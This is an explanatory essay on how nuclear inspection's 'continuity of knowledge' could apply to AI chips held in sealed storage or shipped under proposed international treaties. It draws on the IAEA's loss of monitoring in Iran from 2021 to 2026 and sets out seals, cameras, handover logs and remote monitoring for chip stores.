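# Continuity of knowledge over AI chips in transit and storage, and how to recover it once lost

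## What continuity of knowledge means, and why AI chips would need it

Continuity of knowledge, a term from nuclear inspection, means unbroken, independently held assurance of an item's location, identity and condition since an inspector last verified it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, depends on it whenever its inspectors leave an item they have measured. Researchers have since proposed international agreements that would place AI accelerators, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models, under comparable monitoring. No such treaty on AI chips is known to exist, so the only binding rules of this kind today are those for nuclear inspection.

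### How inspectors preserve a measurement

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses "continuity of knowledge" to define the agency's tools, but has no separate entry for the phrase. Containment means the walls, containers or equipment that maintain continuity of knowledge "by preventing undetected access to, or movement of, the items". Surveillance is the collection of information by inspectors on site or by recording devices such as cameras. A seal joins the movable parts of a container, such as the lid and body, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. An active seal has a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening and closing. A passive seal has no electronics, so an inspector has to examine it to learn whether anyone has opened it. The IAEA treats the seal, the container and the means of attachment as a single sealing system and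 requires inspectors to examine every part, because someone could saw through the base of a crate and leave the seal intact.

These definitions have no legal force. The IAEA compiled the glossary to explain its vocabulary, and a state's obligations to inspectors depend on its own safeguards agreement.

Inspectors use all this equipment largely for economic reasons. Nuclear safeguards rest on accountancy, in which inspectors measure the material and compare the result with the state's records. Inspectors cannot stay at every site, and repeating every measurement at every visit would be slow and expensive, so they use containment and surveillance to cover the time between visits. If an inspector measures a drum of uranium in March, seals it, and returns in September to find the drum undamaged and the seal intact with the correct number, the March measurement can still be used, although the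 September visit adds no new information about the uranium. Inspectors can also "freeze" material they have not yet measured by sealing it until they can.

A custody record can therefore be no more reliable than its baseline, the verified inventory from which it starts, and it becomes less reliable with time. In *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, the American safeguards researchers Blair, Pickett and Bean describe confidence in the record as a function of several factors, including the time since the last measurement, the surveillance of the item's attributes, the authentication of the data, the known failure history of the equipment, and the number and type of data collections. The list doesn't include weights for these factors, but it does show that continuity of knowledge is a matter of degree. An inspector must still eventually decide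 whether enough of it remains to support a conclusion.

When a camera fails or a seal is found broken, the IAEA verifies the material again rather than assuming that it is gone. The nuclear system can tolerate a lost record because it has this fallback, though verifying again can be slow and incomplete. The conflict-research organisation Crisis Group quotes the Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, as warning that any future baseline in Iran would take considerable time and "would have a degree of uncertainty".

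### The proposals that would put chips under monitoring

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) contains an early plan for accounting for chips much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Most of the paper is a history of nuclear verification, but an appendix outlines how inspectors might check a state's declared chips. They would look for attempts to move cutting-edge chips to undeclared sites or operate them there, and for tampering with chips at known sites. Baker calls the outline hypothetical and does not recommend it as policy.

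Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, described a simpler procedure that they think states could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. The general method is to locate the chips once, through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and monitor them from then on. This is continuity of knowledge, though they do not use the term. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips and put less effort into searching for secret data centres. One reason is that distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on the same model, may let many small facilities act as one large one. Another is that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

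A year later the same idea became part of a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point arithmetic operations, the unit of training computation). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 "H100-equivalents" together anywhere else. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

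Under this plan the chips would keep working, mainly to run existing AI models. But consolidating them means shipping them, sometimes across borders, and some would probably be stored in sealed crates until a monitored facility had room for them or a state had a permitted use for them.

These authors disagree about how much of this is feasible, and when. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it now and gave inspectors continuous physical access, but they concede that the political will does not exist. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the great majority of the verification methods they surveyed still need years of research and development, but argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states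 could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they consider workable would need special verification hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust. Baker concludes that substantial preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to ones that nuclear arms control has already managed.

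Aaron Scher co-wrote three of these works, including the one by Harack and colleagues, whose contributors did not each endorse every claim in it. Much of the difference between the works comes from their assumptions rather than from a split between rival camps. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed the worst, for example that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the chips for secret work and that a treaty will have to cover that work. Under such assumptions, an inspector must tell permitted from forbidden computation without learning what the computation is for.

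A chip in a sealed crate with no power supply poses a much narrower problem, because the inspector only needs to know whether anyone has had access to it. Counting, sealing and filming may be enough, and none of them requires new verification hardware. In this sense, storage and transit are the easy part of chip verification, as long as the record has no gaps.

Even a perfect record covers only the chips a state has declared. Baker found that an earlier nuclear inspection system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Seals on declared chips would likewise not reveal hidden stocks, so finding those would depend on intelligence agencies, supply-chain tracking and whistleblowers.

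### One store, four claims

An invented example helps show what a custody record has to prove. A warehouse holds 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 sealed crates, each containing one eight-chip server. The state where the warehouse is located is the holding state. An international inspectorate, the monitoring body, verified the contents on the first day, and that inventory is the baseline. If the accelerators were H100s, they would have cost roughly $300 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Any three crates would contain more chips than the agreement they propose would let anyone keep together outside a monitored facility.

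When the monitoring body reports a year later that the store is in order, it makes four separate claims. This division is analytical and does not come from a treaty, although the IAEA refers to the "identity and integrity" of material under seal.

| Claim | What it asserts about the store | How it can fail while the claims above it still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The store holds 10,000 accelerators. | Someone removes a server and leaves a weighted crate behind. |
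| Identity | They are the same 10,000 individual chips that the baseline lists. | Someone replaces chips with others of the same model. |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the chips' hardware or their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. | Someone opens a server, installs modified firmware and closes it again. |
| Non-use | No chip has run a computation since the baseline. | Someone runs the servers for a month and returns them unchanged. |

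An unbroken record supports all four claims together, because if nobody could have reached a crate, nobody could have emptied it, swapped its contents, modified them or switched them on. Sealing therefore saves effort, since showing that there was no access removes the need to investigate each claim separately.

Once the record fails, each claim needs its own evidence. Inspectors can re-establish the number of chips by counting them. They can re-establish identity only if, before the record failed, someone recorded a feature of each chip that is harder to copy than a printed serial number. Checking integrity requires technical examination, which for 10,000 chips probably means examining a sample. Non-use is the hardest to establish, because a chip that ran for a month and went back into its crate may look much like one that never left it.

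How much each failure matters depends on the agreement. For a treaty that limits the training of AI models, a failure of the non-use claim matters most. If the main worry is smuggling to a third country, the claims about number and identity matter more. The non-use claim does not apply to chips operating in a monitored facility, where the monitoring body has the harder task of determining what the chips are computing.

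### How chips differ from uranium

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, much of which exists in bulk as powder, gas or solution. Every measurement of bulk material carries some error, and a facility operator can try to hide a removal inside that error, which the IAEA calls diversion into "material unaccounted for". Accelerators come in whole units with serial numbers. If a store should hold 10,000 accelerators and holds 9,992, then eight are missing, or one server's worth, and measurement error cannot explain the gap. The closer nuclear parallel is the fuel assembly, which inspectors also treat as a single item.

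Inspectors routinely use the gamma rays or neutrons that uranium emits to identify its isotopes and estimate its quantity without destroying the item. Detectors at an opening in a building can also register nuclear material as it passes through. An AI accelerator without power, by contrast, emits nothing that distinguishes it from any other circuit board. To confirm what is in a crate, an inspector has to open it, image the contents or start the server.

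Substitution is correspondingly easier with chips. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing diverted fuel with dummy assemblies and borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. Both methods would transfer readily to chips. A dummy server in a closed crate may be checked only by a clerk with a list of serial numbers, whereas a dummy fuel assembly has to get past a radiation detector. A borrowed accelerator of the right model is even harder to catch, because it would also pass a functional test.

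The two cases also differ in how much loss is too much. The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 for uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, and 75 kilograms of the isotope for uranium below that level. States have not agreed on such a figure for chips. The closest is the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but it would give less protection over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to drop to about five after one year and about two after two years to give the same protection, unless the agreement's restrictions on research slowed the trend.

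Small thefts could also add up. The IAEA has long guarded against "protracted diversion", the removal of a significant quantity of nuclear material in many small portions. Distributed training would make this approach more useful to a chip thief, because chips taken one crate at a time from several stores would not need to be in the same building to train a model together.

The most important difference for custody is that chips can be used and put back. Uranium used in a reactor contains fission products, and its gamma emissions depend on its history. Uranium that goes into a weapon does not return to the store. A state could take accelerators out of their crates, train a model on them and then return every one, with their number, identities and integrity unchanged. The state would still have the model, as a file it could copy at will.

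This removes much of the nuclear system's fallback, which is to measure the material again. Inspectors can measure a drum of uranium after its seal fails, but they can examine a crate of accelerators and still be unable to tell whether anyone ran the chips. An unbroken record may therefore be the only good evidence that the chips were not used. The IAEA normally applies dual containment and surveillance measures to nuclear material that is difficult to re-verify, so that it depends less on re-verification. By the same reasoning, duplicate monitoring is more justified for a store of chips than for most stores of uranium.

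## How the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge in Iran, 2021 to 2026

The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge in Iran in stages, over more than four years. It lost track first of the machines that enrich uranium and later of the uranium itself. Inspectors could still recover much of the missing knowledge about the uranium if Iran let them back in, but the agency has given up on restoring its record of the machines.

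Two agreements governed the monitoring. Under its safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, Iran must let the IAEA verify its nuclear material. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran made with six powers in 2015, also let the agency monitor the manufacture of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It covered heavy water, which some reactors use, and uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enriched uranium, as well. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began dropping its commitments step by step.

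### Recording without reading

In February 2021 Iran ended the additional monitoring. The IAEA (2021) told its member states that Iran had listed eight measures it would stop on 23 February, including those covering centrifuge parts. Iran called the measures voluntary. In the IAEA's *Joint statement by the Vice-President of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran said its government had to comply with a law that parliament had passed to get sanctions lifted. The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* says Iran had another motive for withholding the camera footage, which was to retaliate for the killing of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, reportedly by Israel.

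Rafael Grossi went to Tehran two days before the deadline and negotiated a compromise, initially for three months. The agency's equipment would keep running and inspectors would keep servicing it, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. The equipment included cameras, an instrument that measured enrichment at the Natanz plant, and a flow meter at the heavy water plant in Khondab. The arrangement was meant to let the agency recover continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to its commitments, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (9 June 2022).

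This could have worked because evidence can be reviewed long after it is collected. If a camera films every rotor that leaves a workshop, an inspector will count the same number of rotors whether they watch the film that week or two years later. If Iran had returned to the deal, the agency could have taken the recordings, worked out what the workshops had made since February 2021, and compared the result with Iran's declaration. If the two had matched, the months without access would have mattered very little.

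The agency still lost the ability to detect a diversion in time to react, and it could not know whether the recordings were usable until someone opened them. The seals also could not force Iran to hand over the evidence behind them. Iran kept physical possession of that evidence and tied its release to sanctions relief, so access to the record depended on a political settlement that never came.

### The missing months at Karaj

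The first permanent loss came four months later. In June 2021 an incident, reportedly an attack, damaged a workshop at Karaj where Iran made centrifuge components. Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras from the workshop. On 9 July the agency wrote to ask about their condition, but Iran did not let inspectors see them until 4 September. Two were intact, one was badly damaged, and Iran said the incident had destroyed the fourth. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*, the remains Iran presented did not include the fourth camera's recording unit or storage medium. The agency asked Iran to find them. It put the storage media from the other three cameras under seal, without knowing whether they were still readable.

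Inspectors had last serviced the equipment and changed its storage media on 24 May, so if that round included Karaj, the missing medium held about a month of recordings at most. A longer gap followed, because the workshop had no cameras until Iran let the agency install replacements in December 2021. The agency could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing during that gap. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), an American research group that dates the end of the gap to January 2022, doubted that the IAEA could ever establish whether Iran had diverted components.

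The rest of the system nearly failed that summer for lack of servicing, which the equipment needed every three months. Iran and the agency had extended their arrangement by one month in May, but the extension ran out on 24 June, and Iran then stopped answering the agency's requests to service the equipment. The three months ended on 24 August. On 7 September Grossi warned that the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge was deteriorating, and five days later he was in Tehran for talks with Mohammad Eslami, the new head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Servicing evidently resumed, since the IAEA reported in June 2022 that Iran had continued to allow it at three-month intervals. The agency would have to open the recordings to learn whether they had gaps from those weeks.

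After Karaj, the IAEA said that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge over Iran's production of rotor tubes (the spinning cylinders of a centrifuge) and bellows (the flexible joints between their sections). It could still check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with all the other information it had, including the surviving recordings. A full record would have let the agency determine for itself how many rotors Iran had made. Checking for consistency is a much weaker test, because an undeclared batch of rotors made at Karaj that autumn would not necessarily have contradicted the other information.

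### The cameras come down

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's Board of Governors censured Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at three undeclared sites. In a letter dated the same day, Iran told the agency to remove the monitoring equipment that its older safeguards agreement did not require. Between 9 and 11 June inspectors took down 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor and the flow meter, and stored this equipment under seal at the facilities where it had been installed. About 40 cameras that the agreement did require stayed in place.

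Grossi said the agency had "three to four weeks" to get the equipment running again. After that, he told reporters, the loss would be a "fatal blow" to reviving the nuclear deal. The parties to a revived deal would need to know how many centrifuges Iran had before they could agree on how many it should give up, and the agency would no longer be able to tell them.

He also explained that the figure came from the agency's knowledge of Iran's facilities and their production capacity, which let it project what they might have made over a short interval. In three weeks, a workshop can produce at most three times its maximum weekly output, and if that is small compared with the total, the added uncertainty is tolerable. Over a year, the same calculation gives a range too wide to be useful. The limit was therefore an expert judgement about Iranian workshops in 2022, and a limit for other equipment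 would need a new estimate of capacity.

Iran did not put the cameras back. More than twelve weeks later, in its September 2022 report in the same series, the IAEA set out what recovery would now take. Iran would have to supply all its related records, and the agency would have to confirm that they were consistent and that the sealed data from 21 February 2021 to 8 June 2022 were complete and accurate. Inspectors would also need additional powers. Even if all of this succeeded, the agency wrote, "considerable challenges would remain" in reconciling Iran's declared inventory of centrifuges and heavy water with the position before February 2021. Grossi repeated the point in a statement to the Board on 12 September (IAEA, 2022).

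Removing the cameras did not affect the sealed recordings, which covered more than fifteen months. But the recordings could only support an estimate of what Iran had on the day they stopped. Any later declaration would include whatever Iran had produced since, and the IAEA had nothing to check that production against. In its November 2022 report, five months into this gap, the agency attributed the difficulty to the gap. It expected that it could eventually establish a new baseline for future monitoring, but it could not exclude that activity during the gap had been significantly different from anything it had previously observed. It warned that the uncertainty would grow for as long as the gap lasted.

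### The uranium goes out of sight

Iran's uranium was still under inspection at this point because Iran continued to apply its safeguards agreement, which covered the material. Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants for another three years, including the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. With Iran's agreement, the agency halted its fieldwork, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

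The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued that September, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began. The agency based this figure on Iran's declarations, its own inspections up to 12 June, and the past performance of the plants. Most of the material was enriched to 5 per cent or less. The greatest concern was the 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. At 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the IAEA's significant quantities, consistent with Grossi's remark that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

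This was a good baseline, because the agency had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of the most sensitive material and less than 2 per cent was estimated. But it described the stock on 13 June 2025, and the material may have moved that same day. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that day that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer.

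Commercial satellite images have been the agency's main substitute for inspections since then. They show craters and collapsed buildings, and in early 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. They cannot show what the vehicles carried. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the material was in the tunnels, but no inspector has been able to check.

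The agency never established continuity of knowledge for a new enrichment facility at Isfahan, which Iran announced on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started, and they have never seen it. The agency does not know exactly where the facility is or whether it contains nuclear material, so inspectors will have no earlier inventory to compare with what they eventually find.

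### Why inspectors have not returned

Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspections would resume. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites the agency as saying that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out by mid-November. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for information on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day. Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation between the two sides.

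The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) describes the correspondence that followed. In January the agency warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted the material. Iran answered that the attacks, and the continuing threat of more, had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. By June the agency could provide no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium.

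Neither side had changed its position much by November 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from that month in which the agency called its lack of information a serious proliferation concern. The agency asked Iran to account for the uranium and let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Standard practice is to verify such highly enriched material every month, but the agency had not done so for seventeen months.

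*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was openly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and said the agency's work had to remain confidential. But it said it was firmly committed to resuming its obligations once legal and practical conditions allowed.

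At the Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the damaged sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect and punished the victim of an attack, according to Iran's state broadcaster (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

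Each account explains part of the gap. The IAEA described the withdrawal of its inspectors as a necessary response to the attacks, and Iran's later decision to suspend cooperation as deeply regrettable. Bomb damage cannot explain the whole gap, because in the months before its June 2026 report the agency also had no access to ten declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had left untouched, apart from the Bushehr nuclear power station. Iran's argument about threats is harder to dismiss, because a state that expects more air strikes has reason to worry about who will learn where its uranium is, whether or not the building that holds it has been damaged.

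The inspections at Bushehr are some evidence against Iran, because they show that inspectors can work under threat where Iran wants them to. Iran reported several attacks on the site in the spring of 2026, and satellite images showed damage about 350 metres from the reactor, yet inspectors worked there in early June and again in September. But Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, so Iran reveals very little by allowing inspections there.

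### Past flows and present stocks

In September 2025 the IAEA wrote that it "will not be able to restore" continuity of knowledge over the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate. By contrast, it wrote that its loss of continuity of knowledge over nuclear material "urgently needs to be addressed", which implies that this loss can still be addressed.

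The agency did not explain why, but most of the reason is the difference between a stock and a flow. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the uranium in the Isfahan tunnels. A flow is an amount that accumulates over a period, such as the rotors that Iran's workshops made between June 2022 and June 2025. An inspector who gets into the tunnels can weigh and sample the uranium that is there now, but nobody can go back and watch the workshops during those three years.

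One complication is that the agency counted the current inventory of centrifuges among the things it cannot restore, and an inventory is a stock. The arithmetic shows why it belongs there:

*centrifuges out of sight = last reliable total + production since then − machines scrapped − machines inspectors can see*

The agency long had a good figure for the final term. Just before the 2025 strikes, it knew of more than 20,000 centrifuges installed in Iran's three operating enrichment plants. But it had no figure for production after June 2022, and only an incomplete one for the sixteen months before that. Without complete production figures, inspectors could not work out how many centrifuges were elsewhere by counting the ones they could see. The same limit applies to any stock whose owner can hide part of it.

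The agency does have a starting total for the uranium. If Iran opened its stores, inspectors could compare what they found with the expected 9,874.9 kilograms, and Iran would have to explain any shortfall. The comparison would be harder than usual because the bombing may have buried or scattered some of the material, and Iran could blame the bombing for a shortfall that had another cause. But since uranium cannot go into a weapon and come back, inspectors would not need to reconstruct the intervening months for any material they found intact at the same enrichment.

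This advantage shrinks with time, which is one reason for the agency's urgency. If Iran has enriched, converted or moved uranium since June 2025, the agency must also account for unrecorded changes to the old total, and more could occur with each month without access. The centrifuge record had already become harder to recover over time. In June 2022 Grossi thought an interruption of a few weeks was tolerable, that November the agency still hoped to recover part of the record, and by 2025 it considered the loss permanent.

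The number of accelerators in a chip store is a stock, and any computation they performed during a gap is a flow. Grossi's reasoning about workshops would give an upper limit on that flow, which is the most the chips could have computed during the gap. To narrow the estimate, inspectors would need something that had kept recording throughout the gap, as the sealed cameras in Iran did until June 2022.

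## Making a custody record that can survive a failure

In a chip store, a monitoring body could avoid the weaknesses of Iran's sealed recordings, which existed only in Iran and could not be checked by anyone outside. Equipment will fail in any store that operates for years, so inspectors have to plan at the start how they would repair the record. The seals, cameras and procedures they need already exist for nuclear material, but how to use them for crates of accelerators still has to be worked out.

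### The baseline and the sealed unit

Inspectors start the record while the crates are open. They count the accelerators, compare the serial numbers with the holding state's declaration, look for signs of alteration, and photograph every crate from all sides. They should also record each chip's fingerprint, a physical variation left by manufacture, because Scher and Thiergart consider basic serial numbers too weak against an adversary.

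Checking only a sample would be quicker, but it could miss a small violation. The plan that Baker outlined relies heavily on random samples, which work well when a violation involves a large share of the items. A violation in a chip store could be much smaller. If three of the 1,250 crates in the example store held dummies, inspectors would have to open about 790 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They may as well open the other 460 too, since every later check depends on this one.

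Next, they decide what to seal. Sealing each accelerator would take 10,000 seals and mean dismantling the servers, which hold eight accelerators each. Sealing only the rooms would take a handful of seals, but one forced door would put every chip in that room in doubt. Sealing shipping containers has the same drawback on a smaller scale. Sealing crates is a reasonable compromise. It takes 1,250 seals, and when one fails, inspectors have eight chips to check.

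The IAEA sometimes monitors an area instead of each item in it. Its laser curtain detects anyone who enters a defined part of a store, and the IAEA reported in 2025 that it had installed the system at five facilities in four states as an efficient alternative to sealing each cask of spent fuel. But a cask weighs many tonnes and takes a crane to move, while two people with a trolley can remove a server. For chips, a monitored area makes more sense as an outer layer around sealed crates, so that inspectors can still rely on the crate seals after someone has entered the room.

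### What each type of seal can prove later

Nuclear inspectors routinely use seals and verified 27,900 of them in 2021, according to the IAEA. Seals are valuable mainly as evidence that inspectors can check long afterwards. Wagman explains in *Small device, big effect* that an inspector can return to a passive seal years later and establish whether anyone has opened the container. Each passive seal has a unique number and a unique pattern on its body, which make it hard to replace with a copy. The IAEA is gradually replacing its older passive seal with one that inspectors can verify on the spot, so fewer seals have to go back to headquarters.

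A passive seal cannot show when someone opened it. Suppose an inspector finds the seal on a crate holding an eight-chip server intact on 1 March and broken on 1 September. Someone could have opened the crate at any time in those six months and kept the server for most of them. The inspector can still count the chips and check their identities, but the only safe assumption about their use is that they were running for the full six months.

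An active seal can greatly narrow this down. If its log shows that the crate was opened only once, from 02:10 to 02:50 on 14 May, and the original server is in the crate, then the server was out for at most forty minutes. That is too short for a useful training run on eight chips, but it may be long enough to tamper with one. The repair therefore only requires checking the server for alteration.

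Active and passive seals work best together on the same crate. The active seal records when the crate was opened, but it stops logging if its battery or electronics fail. The passive seal needs no power, so it would still show whether anyone had opened the crate.

Either type can be defeated. Before the IAEA authorises any equipment, it has its own staff or outside experts look for weaknesses, and testers have defeated some seals in assessments of this kind. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says nuclear-style seals and round-the-clock cameras might be fairly simple to adapt to accelerators, but adds that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken and suggests layering different defences. A monitoring body should also record which model of seal is on each crate, so that if someone later finds a flaw in one model, inspectors can first recheck the crates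 that relied on it.

### Checking the whole crate

The IAEA requires inspectors to examine the container and the closure as well as the seal. This is awkward in a full warehouse, because an inspector can see the front of a crate but not its base or the side against the wall.

The IAEA has the same problem with spent fuel casks, and one of its solutions is to seal the cask to something that cannot move. If the seal is intact, the cask has not moved, so the inspector does not have to lift it to look underneath. A monitoring body could do the same with chips by locking the crates into steel racks, bolting the racks to the floor and sealing the locks. The racks would have to fit closely enough that nobody could reach the hidden sides without moving a crate.

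Fixing crates in place also reduces the work of repairing the custody record later. If a crate's own seal fails but the rack seal is sound, inspectors can compare the crate's exposed side with the baseline photographs without moving it. The IAEA has begun to use laser mapping for larger containers, and inspectors used it to verify spent fuel casks in Canada in 2024.

### Layers that fail separately

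Cameras should cover the doors, the aisles and the loading bay. They do not need a view inside the servers, so the footage should contain few secrets. Using both a camera and a seal to monitor the same crates is an example of dual containment and surveillance. In 2024 or 2025 the IAEA approved such a system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

If a seal's log is unreadable, inspectors can review the camera footage for the missing period. If a camera stops, they can check the seals in its field of view. Either check is much quicker than opening the crates and, unlike opening them, can preserve the non-use claim.

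Two layers are necessary even with very good equipment. The IAEA says its cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems were more than 99.9 per cent reliable in the year to June 2025, measured as the share of uses without a failure. At exactly 99.9 per cent, using 1,250 electronic seals once each would produce about one failure. Two layers that failed independently at this rate would fail together about once in a million uses.

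In practice, the layers rarely fail independently. A power cut can stop every camera and network link in a building, and Iran's letter of June 2022 led to the removal of both cameras and measuring instruments. The layers in a chip store should therefore have separate power supplies and network connections, and at least one layer should work without power or a network.

A camera can also fail without anyone noticing until the next visit. To prevent this, IAEA equipment produces state-of-health data on its working condition and any sign of malfunction or tampering. For a seal this might include the battery level, and for a camera the remaining storage. If the data stops arriving, the monitoring body knows roughly when the device failed and can send a technician while the other layer still covers the crates. Without this data, inspectors who find a failed camera may have to treat the whole period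 since their last visit as unwatched.

With remote transmission, a monitoring device sends its data to the monitoring body and keeps a copy as a backup. The state has to agree to this, but data already sent will survive a fire at the site, the expulsion of inspectors, or a later decision by the state to cut the connection. In Ukraine, remote data collection has helped the IAEA maintain continuity of knowledge at facilities its inspectors have struggled to reach.

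Many states have agreed to remote monitoring by the IAEA. By March 2011 the agency had 258 systems capable of it in 20 countries, according to the Argonne National Laboratory report *Safeguards Approaches for Very Long-Term Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*.

Data from a distant warehouse is only useful if the monitoring body can show that it is genuine. Each device therefore adds a digital signature, so the recipient can check that the data came from that device and that nobody has changed it. If someone compromises the component that protects the signing key, the IAEA can no longer use the device's data to draw conclusions. Every seal and camera in a chip store should have its own key, so that one compromised device does not discredit the others.

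### The handover log

Seals and cameras record physical events, but they do not show who was responsible for a crate at the time. The monitoring body also needs a log of every change of custody, including a move between rooms or a new guard company. Each entry gives the time, the place, the crate and seal numbers, and the condition of the seals. The person who gives up the crate and the person who receives it both sign, and a copy goes to the monitoring body immediately. When someone replaces a seal, the entry lists both the old and new numbers.

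The log lets inspectors narrow a failure to one stage of a journey. If two people signed for a seal as intact at the second stop and it is found broken at the third, inspectors can concentrate on the stage between those stops. The second signature also gives the recipient a reason to check the seal closely, since anyone who signs for a damaged seal without noting the damage will have to answer for it.

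Inspectors cannot attend every handover. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem in Sweden, where a planned repository for spent fuel will need seals applied and removed almost daily for decades. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2017), the IAEA lets a facility's operator either apply seals or remove them, but not both. An operator who could do both might open a container and reseal it. The same rule would suit chips. The holding state's staff could seal a crate under a camera, and only an inspector could open it.

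The monitoring body can then compare the log with the other data. According to Argonne National Laboratory, the operator of the Embalse nuclear power station in Argentina sent the IAEA a weekly declaration of its daily activities. Inspectors came for one week in every 45 days to check the declarations against sealed data from cameras and radiation detectors, and made unannounced visits in between. In a chip store, an opening recorded only in the log or only in a seal's memory would need an explanation.

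### Chips on the move

Much of this protection weakens once the crates leave the building. At Embalse the IAEA could mount a camera on the truck and neutron detectors on the spent-fuel flask, but the fuel travelled only from a welding station to a nearby store. A shipment of accelerators may spend weeks on lorries and ships, and no detector on the outside of a crate can confirm that the chips are still inside.

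A shipment in transit may be out of contact for days, for example in a steel container in a ship's hold, so silence does not necessarily mean that a device has failed. The seals and cameras have to store signed data and send it when they reconnect. The monitoring body also needs a schedule of expected contact to tell an ordinary silence from a suspicious one. The handover log becomes more important because custody passes between drivers, port staff and shipping companies while other evidence becomes scarcer.

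There are no fixed cameras along the route, so a battery-powered camera inside the container has to take their place. Baker proposes video throughout transit and a time limit on each journey, so that a late arrival is a warning sign. He also suggests that sites might have to hold chips for a minimum period before sending them on. Otherwise an operator could always claim that the chips an inspector asked to see had just left.

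One proposed way to locate the chips themselves is for trusted servers at known places to send a chip a signal and time its response, which limits how far away it can be. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers this a relatively cheap way to follow chips in almost real time, but warns that it offers limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. A chip cannot respond when it is switched off, as it is supposed to be under a storage agreement. A tracker in the container can report its own position, but someone could remove the chips and leave the tracker behind. During transit, the seals and the camera therefore have to provide the evidence that the chips are still with the tracker.

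The crates should keep their own seals inside the sealed container. If a customs officer opens the container, inspectors can check the crate seals instead of recounting the whole shipment.

### Physical custody or checks built into the chip

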